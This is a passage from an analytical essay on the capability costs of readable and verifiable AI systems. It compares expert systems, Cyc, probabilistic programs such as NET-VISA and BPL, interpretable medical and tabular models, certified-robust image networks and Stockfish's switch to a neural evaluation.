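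In a 2023 paper, Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus put the labour at 2,000 person-years, nearly six times the original estimate. Yuxi Liu's 2025 essay *Cyc* gives a total of about 30 million assertions and a cost of $200 million. That many assertions over 2,000 person-years is around 60 per person per working day, so many of them must have been simple facts or produced in bulk.

Cyc's builders also had to deal with interactions between statements. They divided the knowledge into contexts that could contradict one another, so that vampires could exist in the context of *Dracula* and nowhere else. General logical reasoning over so many statements was too slow, so they wrote more than 1,000 special-purpose reasoning programs.

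Lenat's company, Cycorp, survived for decades on government and commercial contracts, including one to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for medical studies. But Cyc never became able to educate itself by reading. Liu concludes that Cyc's known commercial successes came from ordinary expert-system and database methods that larger companies also sold, and finds no evidence that its common sense gave it an advantage.

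Lenat and Marcus defended the project a month before Lenat died in August 2023. They argued that Cyc could show every step of its reasoning, which the language models of the time could not reliably do, and that future systems should combine the two. The argument is sound but incomplete, because traceable reasoning is worth much less in a system that cannot answer most questions. Cycorp also kept most of its knowledge base private and published few test results, so outsiders could not check the praise or the criticism very thoroughly.

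### Costs of transparency and costs of writing by hand

Getting knowledge out of specialists and into a program was difficult, and researchers called this problem the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. It accounts for much of the labour on Cyc and a good part of that on XCON. The problem comes from writing knowledge by hand, so not all readable systems have it. The decision tree that controlled the simulated building in Tucson, for example, came from data and required no interviews with heating engineers.

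The rule format caused part of the bottleneck. Heckerman notes that doctors find it easier to judge how likely a disease is to cause a symptom than how strongly a symptom points to a disease. Certainty factors usually required the second judgment, because MYCIN had to reason from symptoms to causes.

Brittleness, the tendency to fail badly on cases that the rules do not cover, also comes mainly from writing rules by hand, because people write them for the situations they think of. Bobrow and colleagues point out that MYCIN had no model of how diseases cause symptoms, and that the rules in such systems often leave out the limits of the knowledge they encode. Trained networks fail on unfamiliar cases too, as the Go programs did, but collecting examples takes much less work than writing rules, so developers can expose a network to far more situations before anyone relies on it.

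Interactions between rules are closer to a real drawback of transparency. A short rule is easy to read because it leaves out most of what its effect depends on. If the rules include all of those dependencies, as in the burglary example, they become too numerous to read. A neural network can store the same dependencies in its weights because nobody expects to read them. The AT&T system suggests that a better language can reduce this problem, as can the probability networks that Heckerman recommends, in which an earthquake and a burglary are competing explanations for the same alarm.

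The clearest loss from requiring transparency would be knowledge that nobody could read even if a machine found it, such as how to recognise a face. These histories hardly test that loss, because engineers built expert systems for tasks that specialists could explain in words and left the judgments that were hardest to write down to the user. MYCIN, for example, asked the doctor whether an earlier dose of a drug had been "adequate" and relied on the answer.

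Some of the problems with expert systems came from hardware and markets, and had little to do with hand-written rules. XCON's first version was too slow for production, so DEC rewrote the rule interpreter in a faster language. In 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran many expert systems collapsed because cheaper general-purpose machines had caught up. Companies that lost money in that collapse had no particular reason to blame readable rules.

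The histories alone cannot establish how much each cause contributed. Nobody trained a neural network on DEC's orders in 1980, and the computers of the time could not have trained a large one, so XCON can be compared only with the conventional programs that failed earlier. The well-known cases are also unusual. In *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987) called theirs one of very few rule-based expert systems that had ever entered operation. Most of the others failed or stalled before anyone could learn how much work maintaining them would take.

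### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* makes the best-known generalisation from histories like these. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), argued that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In his account, researchers build their own understanding of a task into a program, which helps at first and satisfies them. Progress then levels off, and eventually someone overtakes them with a simpler method and much more computing power. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In speech recognition, programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods in the 1970s.

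None of these is an expert system, but the same reasoning applies. The price of computing fell enormously between 1984 and 2023, while the price of a person-year did not. A method that depended on person-years was therefore likely to lose to one that depended on computing, as long as both could do the task. Language models have strengthened the case since Sutton wrote, because training on text gave them much of the everyday knowledge that Lenat wanted.

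Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, replied within days in *A Better Lesson* that people were still building in knowledge. For example, people designed image-recognition networks to treat a shape the same way wherever it appears in a picture. Brooks is right, but his point does not support expert systems, because designing one structure for all images takes far less labour than describing each thing that might appear in them.

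A stronger objection is that some knowledge consists of people's decisions. Wright and colleagues mention compatibility rules that AT&T's marketing department had imposed. No amount of computing could discover such a rule before the company announced it, and afterwards the easiest way to get it right is to write it down. Tax law and much of XCON's subject matter are similar. Sutton's lesson is much more convincing for perception and common sense, where there are no written rules to copy.

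Sutton's lesson is also about hand-written knowledge and has little bearing on readability. He names learning and search as the two methods that keep improving with more computing, and people can read a search algorithm and prove things about it. His essay therefore gives a good reason to expect another Cyc to fail, but a much weaker reason to expect systems that computers build and people can read to fail.

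### Rules written by language models

If labour was the main obstacle, language models might remove it, since they can write rules in seconds. The constructability proposal depends on this. Some of the best evidence comes from games. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave a language model the rules of a game in English and some records of play. The model wrote a Python program that listed the legal moves and worked out the result of each, and a standard search algorithm used the program to choose moves. In nine of ten games, this did at least as well as having the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro choose moves directly. The researchers had invented four of the games, so the model could not have remembered a program for those.

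For these tasks, the readable program took almost no labour to produce and improved performance. But a game has a short and complete rule book, and a computer can test the program against recorded play. XCON's maintainers had neither advantage, because they had to learn the rules from DEC's engineers.

Tax is a harder case because its rules were written for people. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested language models that turned tax problems into logic programs for a conventional solver. The results improved greatly when the tax statutes were already available as logic and the model only had to translate the facts of each case. The researchers estimated that such a system, including the penalties for its mistakes, would cost well below the $270 that an average American spends on filing taxes. A person can check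 the logic version of the statutes once and reuse it for every taxpayer, but the facts are different each time, and a mistranslated fact gives a wrong answer even if the rules are correct.

Larger programs have the same problem as XCON. Srikanth and colleagues' system rewrote a research agent with little human labour, and the result was ordinary code, but nobody could readily explain why the agent had improved.

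The remaining labour is therefore in checking. If a language model had proposed all of XCON's roughly 3,100 rule changes a year, reviewing them at half an hour each would have taken about 1,550 hours, less than one person's working year. At one minute each, Cyc's 30 million assertions would take 250 person-years to review, an eighth of the labour Cyc needed. Both estimates hold only if a reviewer can judge a rule by reading it in isolation. Every rule in the burglary example would have passed such a review, so the reviewer would also need a way to test what the rules do together.

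## Probabilistic programs as a middle course

The burglary rules failed together because each one ignored other explanations for the evidence. A probabilistic program accounts for those explanations automatically, because people write down how causes produce evidence and the computer works backwards from the evidence to the causes.

### Working backwards from two stations

Suppose a small program models one hour of listening for underground explosions. The probability of an explosion in that hour is 0.01. Each of two seismic stations reports a signal with probability 0.9 if there is an explosion and 0.1 if there is none. Run forwards, the program simulates hours of this kind. To run it backwards, the user enters what the stations reported, and the program computes the probability that there was an explosion.

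If both stations report, only two stories fit:

- There was an event and both stations detected it: 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0081.
- There was no event and both stations gave a false alarm: 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0099.

The probability of an event is therefore 0.0081 / (0.0081 + 0.0099) = 0.45. Both stations are fairly reliable, but events are so rare that a double false alarm is slightly more likely than a real detection. If one station reports and the other stays silent, the probability returns to exactly 0.01, because the silence counts as evidence even though nobody wrote a rule about it.

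The program's answer depends on its assumption that the two stations' false alarms are independent. If every storm that sets off one station also sets off the other, the chance of a double false alarm is 0.1 instead of 0.01, and the probability of an event falls from 0.45 to 0.076. A seismologist who reads the program can spot this assumption and change it, but a proof that the computer did the arithmetic correctly would not reveal it.

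### What approximation does to checking

A large model allows too many possible explanations of the data for a computer to add up their probabilities one by one. If each of ten signals may be noise or come from one of three events, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 ways to assign them, and a real monitoring network records thousands of signals a day. No exact method is likely to be fast on every program. Consider the logic puzzles that Katz and colleagues turned into networks. A program could toss a coin to set each variable in a puzzle, then check whether all the puzzle's conditions hold. The probability that they hold is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a method that was fast and exact on every program would quickly solve every such puzzle.

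Practical systems therefore approximate, and the method they use affects how far anyone can check the answer.

Rejection sampling runs the program forwards many times and discards every run that disagrees with the observations. In 100,000 simulated hours, both stations report in about 1,800 of them, and about 810 of those contain an event, which gives 45% again. The likely error is easy to calculate and is about one percentage point here. But if the stations also record arrival times to the second, almost no simulated hour matches the real one, and the method becomes too slow to be practical.

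Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) starts from one explanation and repeatedly proposes small random changes. It accepts or rejects each change by a rule that makes the time spent on each explanation proportional, in the long run, to that explanation's probability. The method can handle detailed observations, but no general test shows whether a run has lasted long enough. If two very different explanations both fit, the method can stay near one and never find the other.

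Variational inference fits a simpler formula to the answer. It is fast, but it often overstates certainty, and users rarely know by how much. A greedy search looks only for the most probable explanation. Anyone can recompute the score of the explanation it finds and compare it with a rival's, but a better explanation may still exist.

With any of these methods, a readable model can still produce a wrong answer because of an error in the inference, so engineers have to test the inference separately.

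### Listening for nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna collects signals from about 120 seismic stations. Its software has to work out which events caused the signals, although as many as 90% of them are false. The program it used, Global Association, grouped signals using hand-tuned rules of thumb. It missed nearly a third of the events that mattered, and about half of the events it reported were spurious, so a large team of analysts corrected its lists.

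Arora, Russell and Sudderth (2013), in *NET-VISA*, describe a probabilistic replacement, which puts into practice Russell's case for building from understood components. The model has a few main parts:

- Events happen about 4.6 times an hour, mostly near the sites of past earthquakes, and each extra unit of magnitude makes them ten times rarer.
- An event sends out up to 14 kinds of wave. Standard tables predict when each should arrive, and the model allows for errors in those predictions.
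- A station's chance of detecting a wave depends on the event's size, depth and distance.
- Stations also produce false signals, including spurious ones in the tail of an earlier signal.

People took this structure from seismology, and the computer estimated the numbers from two and a half months of records in about an hour. NET-VISA finds events with a greedy search. It first treats every signal as false, then traces signals back to possible sources. It repeatedly reassigns signals, adjusts each event's place, time and size, and deletes any event that explains its signals less well than noise would. Arora and colleagues found this faster and more accurate than simple MCMC.

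They tested both programs on a week containing 832 events that analysts had confirmed. Global Association missed 30.3% of them and NET-VISA missed 11.5%. NET-VISA thus reduced missed events by about 60% without reporting more false events. It also found real events that the analysts had missed. Of 132 events in a more complete American list, the analysts had found 3% and NET-VISA found 14.4%.

The gain came partly from counting a station's failure to detect a signal as evidence, which Global Association did not do when it located events. However, the greedy search returns only one location even when another also fits well. For one event near New Zealand with two such locations, NET-VISA reported only the one about 220 km from the analysts' choice. A full set of probabilities would have shown both.

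NET-VISA had another weakness, which its readable model helped to explain. It found 17 of the 31 events deeper than 400 km, while the older program found 20. The sample is small, but an obvious possible cause is the model's assumption that events were equally likely at every depth down to 700 km. A later version uses historical depths instead.

Global Association was also written by hand, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much capability NET-VISA loses by avoiding neural networks. *PyOcto* (2023) describes two neural networks, PhaseLink and GENIE, that also match signals to events. To measure the loss fairly, researchers would need to test these networks against NET-VISA on the treaty's own data.

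The CTBTO adopted the program slowly. Kushida, Kebede and colleagues (2017), who worked there, reported better performance in preliminary tests but urged caution about replacing a key part of the system. According to *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017), one obstacle was that NET-VISA could not detect events in places with no history of earthquakes, where a country might well test a bomb. But the 2013 model spreads 0.1% of its location probability evenly over the whole Earth, so such a place starts with at least a thousandth of the weight it would have under an even spread. Strong evidence can easily outweigh this low starting weight. North Korea's 2013 test scored 821.5 on the program's logarithmic scale even though its location lowered the score by 12.7. A much weaker explosion would produce less evidence to offset such a reduction.

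Since January 2018, analysts have reviewed NET-VISA's additional events after finishing the older program's list. Ali, Qorbani and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA*, found that this added about seven events a day to the analysts' list, an increase of 4.6%. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that a working group of the signatory states has accepted NET-VISA's list as the analysts' starting point, 16 years after the project began.

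The version they accepted also changes less often. NET-VISA used to re-estimate its numbers every week from about three months of data, and experts worried that a faulty update could disrupt operations. Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues (2025), in *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA*, instead estimated them from about ten years of data, so that the same numbers could be used for a year or longer. In their eight-week test, this added stability did not measurably reduce the program's capability, and the share of the analysts' events that it found rose from 0.770 to 0.780.

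### Learning a character from one example

Seismologists already had equations and travel-time tables to put into a model. There are no such tables for handwriting, but people know roughly how a pen makes a letter. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) describes a system called Bayesian Program Learning (BPL) that uses this knowledge.

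BPL treats each character as a small program for drawing it. The model chooses a number of strokes, builds each from short pen movements and sets how the strokes join. It then adds variation like that in human handwriting and renders the result as an image. Given one image, BPL searches for stroke sequences that could have produced it and keeps the five best. To decide whether two images show the same character, it measures how well the program inferred from one explains the other.

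In the main test, people and machines saw one example of each of 20 characters from an unfamiliar alphabet and had to match a new image to one of them. Random guessing would be wrong 95% of the time.

| | Error rate |
|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% |
| People | 4.5% |
| Network trained to compare pairs of images | 8.0% |
| Standard image-recognition network | 13.5% |

Some of BPL's lead came from richer data, because it had learned about strokes from recordings of people drawing characters in 30 other alphabets, while the networks had only the finished images. The lead was also brief, as Sutton's bitter lesson predicts. In 2017 Shyam, Gupta and Dukkipati reported an error rate of 1.5% for a network that repeatedly switched its attention between two images and had no built-in knowledge of pens.

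Classification was only one of five tasks in the original challenge. The others were splitting a character into strokes, drawing new examples of it, inventing characters in the style of an alphabet and inventing them freely. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) reviewed three years of work and found notable progress on classification but less on the other four tasks. Some researchers had also made the classification test easier. The paper concluded that recent methods were still far from learning characters as people do.

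Their review predates modern image generators. In *Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023), Boutin and colleagues found that such generators had begun to approach human performance at drawing new versions of a sketch from one example, but still fell short in originality and recognisability. BPL's remaining advantage is that one model, which people can inspect, performs all five tasks. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), which presents the challenge, had already suggested combining programs like BPL with deep learning.

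### Programs written by language models

Experts spent years on NET-VISA's model, and it is useless for anything but monitoring events. Language models can now write a new probabilistic program for each question. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, tested this on short stories about sports. A story might say who won several canoe races and then ask how strong one of the rowers is. The system works in stages:

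1. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, translates the observations and questions into code.
2. It writes down background knowledge that the story leaves out, such as that stronger athletes tend to row faster, and lists which quantities depend on which.
3. It writes a complete probabilistic program from these notes.
4. Rejection sampling runs the program and answers the questions.

Wong and colleagues compared the programs' answers with those of about 80 people in each of two experiments. In a third, with 20 people, the stories also contained details that other participants had made up, such as injuries or performance-enhancing drugs. A fixed, hand-written model could not have taken these details into account. In all three experiments, the programs' answers matched people's more closely than the same language model's answers did, whether it answered directly or reasoned in writing first. The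 spread of the programs' answers was about as close to the spread of people's answers as one half of the participants' answers was to the other half's.

This is good evidence that the programs capture how people reason about such stories, but not that the answers are correct, since the stories were invented and people can share a mistake. The system also accepted the first program that ran and returned a result, without checking whether the program's assumptions were sensible.

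*PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write the rules of a video game from less than a minute of play. Each rule is a few lines of Python expressing something like "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". The system turns each rule into a set of probabilities, raises them to the power of a learned weight and multiplies the results across rules.

Suppose a player standing beside a wall presses "left". One rule gives probabilities of 0.8 for moving left, 0.1 for staying put and 0.1 for moving right, with a weight of 1. A rule about walls gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, with a weight of 2. The products are 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.008, 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.064 and 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001. Scaling them to add up to 1 gives a probability of 0.88 that the player stays put. If the weights were swapped, the player would move left with the same probability. The system fits the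 weights to recorded play and removes rules with very low weights.

A planner then used the finished model to choose moves. In Pong, scores run from −21 to 21. In Montezuma's Revenge, a score of 100 means the player collected the first key. Piriyakulkij and colleagues also altered both games, for instance by adding balls, opponents or ladders, and provided no new demonstrations.

| Player | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma |
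|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| WorldCoder (one short program) | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model choosing moves | −20.0 | −20.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Neural network, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Neural network, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World practised for at most 3,000 steps, so it learned far more from each step than the network did. It still lost badly at Pong, and the network overtook it after about a million steps. The planner was also less reliable in Montezuma's Revenge than the table suggests, succeeding in only five of nine attempts in a separate test. The model correctly predicted the game's whole next state in 31% of test frames.

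For both games, the researchers also needed a program to identify the objects on the screen. The existing one was so unreliable that they had to repair it by hand for each game, which kept them from testing the full set of Atari games.

### What can be checked when the author is opaque

Once a language model has written a probabilistic program, the program no longer depends on the language model. Engineers can freeze it, read it, test it on new data and run it with an inference method they trust. If the inference is sound, the answers follow from the program's assumptions, whether a person or a language model wrote the program.

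The assumptions are harder to check. Suppose a language model wrote the two-station program and set the false-alarm rate at 0.05 instead of 0.1. The probability of an event after two reports would rise from 0.45 to 0.77. Both rates look reasonable, and nobody could choose between them by reading the code. NET-VISA's rates are more trustworthy because they come from records of what each station detected. The numbers in Wong and colleagues' system are a language model's estimates of what is plausible, and a story about an imaginary canoe race has no records to compare them with.

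A missing cause is even harder to notice, because no line in the program is wrong. A useful test would be to have the language model write ten programs for the same question and compare their answers. Wide disagreement would show that the answer depends on arbitrary choices, but all ten programs could leave out the same cause.

The length of these programs also limits how much of them people can review. PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge has more than 4,000 lines, which would take a reviewer about 20 hours at 200 lines an hour, and the system can revise the model whenever it gets more gameplay data. As with XCON's rules, each line's effect depends on other lines, but here it also depends on the learned weights. Still, a reviewer can find the rule behind a bad prediction, delete it, and rerun the model to see what changes, which is a more precise repair than a neural network usually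 allows.

How much checking makes sense depends on how long people will use the program. The CTBTO could spend years testing one model because it would apply that model to millions of signals. If a system writes a new model for every question, nobody will review most of them, so users have to rely on the language model's record of writing good ones.

### Where explicit models have been competitive

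Explicit models can learn quickly even without a language model. *AXIOM* (2025) describes a game-playing program that starts from raw pixels but uses no neural networks. It assumes that the screen contains objects, that each moves in one of a few simple ways and that they can affect one another. When an object does something that no existing part of the model explains, AXIOM adds a part. On simple games with a limit of 10,000 steps, it learned from less experience than the neural networks it was compared with and had at most about a tenth as many adjustable numbers. The assumption about objects suits these games well, so the result does not show that AXIOM could learn from ordinary video.

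The approach has done best where people already knew how causes produce the data and examples were scarce. NET-VISA was built around the physics of seismic waves, BPL around pen strokes, and AXIOM around moving objects. This built-in knowledge replaced data that a neural network would have needed. When data is plentiful, the advantage shrinks or disappears, as it did on Pong and in classifying characters.

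Probabilistic programs have not been competitive at tasks where nobody can write down how the data arises, such as recognising objects in ordinary photographs or holding an open-ended conversation. Wong and colleagues needed a language model to read the stories. For tasks like these, a probabilistic program can make the reasoning after perception easier to inspect, but an opaque component still determines what the program reasons about.

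## Measured costs in prediction, image recognition and chess

Researchers have directly compared restricted and unrestricted systems on predictions from tables of data, image recognition and chess, but NET-VISA's designers did not test it against a neural network.

### Pneumonia and the asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that trained several kinds of program to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate program, which learned readable rules, found that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked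 so well that they died less often than other patients. A program that used this pattern to choose outpatients would have turned away people who badly needed hospital care.

The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same thing. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in a network, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed fixing. Instead, they chose logistic regression, which gives each fact about a patient a weight and adds up the results. They only had to change one weight to fix the asthma problem.

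Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which held 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients. They used a generalised additive model, which replaces each weight with a curve, such as one for age and another for heart rate. The model calculates a patient's risk score by adding the heights of the curves at that patient's values. A fuller version also used ten of the 1,035 possible pairs of facts, and people can view the effect of each of the ten as a coloured grid.

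The first column gives the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random survivor, so guessing would score 0.5. The second column gives the same measure for patients who returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with those who did not. Random forests and boosted trees both combine many decision trees, usually too many for a person to read.

| | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
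|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairs was the best on the first task and nearly tied for best on the second. The 1990s neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia data, so it roughly matched the additive model.

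The additive model had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could see it on the graph and redraw the graph. Other graphs suggested that chest pain and heart disease lowered the risk, probably because those patients also got care sooner. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the summary of a later talk, explains that nobody had noticed these patterns because the rules from the 1990s had not mentioned either condition. Reading the rules had therefore revealed only some of what another model could learn from the same data.

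Accuracy scores could not have revealed any of these faults. The test patients had received the same intensive care as the training patients, so a model that relied on the asthma pattern scored better. Correcting the pattern would probably lower the score slightly, which would look like a loss of capability in a simple comparison of accuracy.

### Rudin's case against the trade-off

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. The claim is mainly about data whose columns already mean something, such as a person's age or number of past arrests. Rudin argues that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones on such data when it is properly prepared.

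One example is COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors. A program called CORELS searched records from Broward County, Florida, and produced a model that predicts an arrest within two years if any of these is true:

- The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences.
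- The person has more than three earlier offences.

The two models had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms. The short one is also easier to use correctly. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

However, COMPAS is not a neural network. Experts designed it, and Rudin notes that people could probably understand it if its owner published it. The comparison is therefore good evidence that 130 factors added little to three rules, but weak evidence about opaque learned models. Rudin's credit-scoring example is more relevant. In 2018 the company FICO ran a contest that required entrants to build an opaque model of who would fail to repay a loan and then explain it. A team that included Rudin entered a readable additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that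 readable and opaque models performed equally well on FICO's data.

Rudin's explanation is that many quite different models usually fit a limited set of records about equally well. The more of them there are, the more likely it is that at least one is simple enough to read, though finding it can be hard. CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimizes the error rate plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, a rule stays only if it removes at least one percentage point of error. Checking every possible list would take too long, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out most of them without checking each one. It finished the Florida search in under a minute.

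Under this explanation, whether a readable model is "about equally good" depends on the best model found so far. If someone finds a much better one, the readable models may no longer come close.

### A larger test on tables

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) set up *TabArena*, a continuing test that can detect such a change. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier studies and kept 51 that represent real prediction problems. They run most methods in one default configuration and 200 random ones, and report results for the default, the best configuration and a combination of several.

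Methods receive Elo ratings, as chess players do. One method beats another on a dataset if its error is lower. A method rated 400 points above another should win ten comparisons out of eleven. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists the ratings as of late 2026. The last column gives the average percentage by which the best method on each dataset had a lower error than the listed method.

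| Method | Type | Elo | Error gap to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Readable | 988 | 33.8% |
| Explainable boosting machine | Readable, additive | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 1,359 | 17.8% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Foundation model | 1,859 | 7.6% |
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% |

The explainable boosting machine is a widely used additive model of the kind Caruana and colleagues tested. A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. It takes the completed rows of a new table as input and predicts the missing answers without further training.

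*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) repeats a common claim that explainable boosting machines are about as accurate as XGBoost. This is nearly true with default settings, where their Elo ratings were 1,192 and 1,209. With tuning and combining, which the table assumes, XGBoost should beat the explainable boosting machine in 65% of comparisons, LightGBM in 71% and Kumo-Tabular in 98%. Elo ratings measure how often a method wins, not by how much, so the error gap is a better guide to how much accuracy a user would lose.

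The additive model still performs only slightly worse than boosted trees, the usual opaque choice when Rudin was writing. Both perform considerably worse than the best methods of 2026, so most of that gap seems to come from training on other tables in advance, which could in principle also help a readable model. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes one attempt at this, GAMformer, a pretrained network that produces the curves of an additive model for each new table.

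The average also combines a smaller gap on tasks where the answer is a category with a larger gap on tasks where it is a quantity. On the 38 category datasets, the additive model scored 1,302 and LightGBM 1,416. On the 13 quantity datasets, the scores were 1,150 and 1,515. The second gap is uncertain because it comes from only 13 datasets, but it is large enough to matter to anyone who predicts prices or demand.

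Rudin objected in advance to tests of this kind because they give every method a fixed table. In practice, people who understand a model can use it to find faults in the data and then try again. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on fixed data, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data led to significant improvements. TabArena cannot measure that benefit, and a model would score higher on it by relying on something like the asthma pattern.

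### Networks whose robustness can be proved

A curve for each pixel of a photograph would be useless, because one pixel's brightness means almost nothing by itself. For images, researchers have measured how much performance is lost under a different restriction. They train a network that nobody can read, but in a way that lets a verifier prove something about its behaviour.

A computer usually stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255. A certificate at 2/255 covers one picture and guarantees that the network's answer stays the same if each number changes by up to 2, in any combination. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly and the verifier can certify.

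The usual way to make a network robust is adversarial training. For each training picture, a program searches for the small change that misleads the network most, and the network then trains on the altered picture. The search can miss the worst change, so good results don't prove that the network is robust. Certified training adjusts the weights until even the worst values in the ranges from bound propagation give the right answer. Those ranges include values the network can't produce, so this method rules out many accurate networks.

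Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, combined the two methods. They first trained a network adversarially, then used it as a teacher for a second network of the same design that also had to keep its ranges narrow. These are their results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs of ten kinds of object:

| Allowed change | Network | Unaltered pictures | Under attack | Certified |
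|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| 2/255 | Certified | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| 8/255 | Teacher | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% |
| 8/255 | Certified | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |

The best unrestricted networks, which are far larger and do not have to resist attacks, classify about 99% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Much of the loss therefore comes from using a small network and requiring it to be robust. Making the robustness provable lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by a further 9.5 percentage points at 2/255 and 19.9 points at 8/255.

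The certified networks also resisted actual attacks slightly less well than their teachers did, so someone worried only about known attacks would do better with the teacher. Certification guarantees that, for 65 pictures in 100, no attack of the stated size can succeed, including attacks nobody has invented yet. The teachers' figure of "about 0%" is rough. The verifier failed on the first ten pictures it tried, with 1,000 seconds for each, but that would happen about a third of the time even if it could certify 10% of pictures.

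*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why robustness can lower accuracy. Suppose 100 features of a picture each average +0.2 for cats and −0.2 for dogs, with independent random variation of standard deviation 1. One feature alone identifies the animal 58% of the time, but the average of all 100 does so 98% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.4 can make cats look like dogs and vice versa, so that the average is right only 2% of the time. A robust classifier has to ignore these features and rely on stronger clues, even if those are right only 90% of the time.

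The size of the loss also depends on the network's design and the kind of certificate. SortNet, whose architecture limits how quickly its outputs can change, reached 40.4% certified accuracy at 8/255 and 54.8% ordinary accuracy, both higher than for the certified network in the table. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 85.4% ordinary and 44.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, but its certificates limit the total change to the picture instead of the change to each number, so the figures are not directly comparable.

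Progress is slow. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) treats improvements of one or two percentage points as significant for the field. Ladner and colleagues say that better training helps little if the proofs take too long to complete, and that proof time is becoming a major obstacle.

### Stockfish replaces its hand-written judgment

The free chess program Stockfish allows an unusually clean comparison because its developers replaced one part and kept the rest. Stockfish searches through possible moves and replies, and an evaluation function estimates who is winning in the positions it reaches. Until 2020, experts wrote that function by hand from chess concepts and tuned it through test games. In August 2020, the developers added a small neural network, NNUE, that could do the same job using only basic information about the position.

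They tested the change by having the two versions play each other with equal thinking time. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports 60,000 fast games, of which the network version won 24,193, drew 27,264 and lost 8,543. With a draw counted as half a point, it scored 63.0%. A score of *s* corresponds to an Elo difference of 400 × log₁₀(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which here is 93 points. In 40,000 games with more time and eight processor threads, the difference was 89 points.

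The network takes longer to evaluate a position. Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, reports that the new version examined about half as many positions per second. It still played better because its evaluations were more accurate. Stockfish's announcement of version 14 puts the program's average progress at about 80 Elo points a year over five years, so this one change added more than an average year's progress.

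The hand-written function was still useful at first. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the developers soon gained about 20 points by using the network only in positions where the two sides had fairly equal material and the old function in the rest. But the network kept improving. *SF wiki exploration*, a post that quotes Stockfish's documentation, says that the old function was about 250 points weaker and that the developers removed it in August 2023. With that gap, the hand-written version would score about 19% against the network version. The loss in rating from using only readable parts had grown from about 90 points to 250 in three years, probably in part because the developers had little reason to keep improving the old function.

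Stockfish's search and the part that lists the legal moves are still conventional code that people can read, so engineers could prove that it never plays an illegal move, whatever the network outputs. They could not prove that its moves are good, because the network may have blind spots like those of the Go programs.

The hand-written version could already beat any human player, so losing 250 points hardly matters to someone who wants a strong opponent at home. The loss does matter a great deal in a tournament between programs.

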